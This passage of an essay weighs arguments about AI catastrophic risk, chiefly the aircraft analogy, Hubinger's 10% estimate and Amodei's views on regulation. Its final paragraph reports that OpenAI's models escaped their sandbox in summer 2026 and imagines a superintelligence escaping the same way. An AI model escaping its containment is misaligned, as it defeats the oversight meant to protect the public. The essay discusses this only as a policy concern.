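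Critics charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes a study that tested this by showing more than 10,000 people different accounts of AI. Accounts of future catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but didn't reduce their concern about present harms such as bias, disinformation and lost jobs, which remained the greater worry.

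This is good evidence that individuals can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about politicians and reporters, who have limited time and space. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were again discussing existential risk while neglecting dangers that exist now, such as military AI systems already used to kill people. She has worked at a frontier lab too, so anyone who thinks lawmakers should listen to insiders has the same reason to listen to her.

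### The aircraft analogy

The best-known version of the aircraft analogy appeared in *The New York Times* in March 2023. Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone aboard. They took the numbers from AI Impacts' 2022 survey. Most of the researchers in that survey probably hadn't built any of the leading models, so they were more like aeronautics professors than the plane's engineers. The Boeing version that Axios used in 2026 is better on this point, because Hubinger works for a company that builds the models.

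Both versions understate the problem in one way, because a nervous passenger can take a train, but nobody can opt out of living in a world with superintelligence. If the danger is real, the companies are exposing billions of people to a risk they never agreed to take. That is a strong argument for giving the public a say, whether the right number is 10% or 2%.

The analogy also assumes that staying on the ground is safe. That assumption fails for a single AI company if, as Amodei believes, others will take off anyway with everyone on board. But a government can ground every airline in its territory and negotiate with other countries about theirs, so the analogy is more persuasive as an argument for regulation than for Anthropic stopping alone.

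The plane analogy also leaves out the benefits of the flight. Few people would accept a 10% chance of death for a vacation, but someone might accept it to reach an operation that would save their life. Amodei's hopes for curing disease make AI look more like the flight to the operation. The trade-off is much worse for a healthy young person, and people who want to take the risk can't do so without imposing it on everyone else.

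In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself compares frontier models to airplanes, which have to pass safety tests before they carry passengers. No regulator would certify a plane whose head of safety gave it a one-in-ten chance of disaster. But most of the risk in Hubinger's 10% estimate comes from systems that nobody has built. The estimate is therefore a reason to refuse permission for a new model if its developers can't show that it is safe, and a much weaker reason to withdraw the models already in use.

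In his second essay, Amodei objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats 10% as a property of the technology. But it doesn't help the case for taking off soon, because if engineers can make the plane safer by working on it for longer, passengers have more reason to wait.

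Aircraft makers also learn a lot from test flights, which put only a small crew at risk. AI companies can test a model in a sandbox before releasing it, but OpenAI's models escaped theirs in the summer of 2026. If a superintelligence escaped in the same way, everyone would be at risk.
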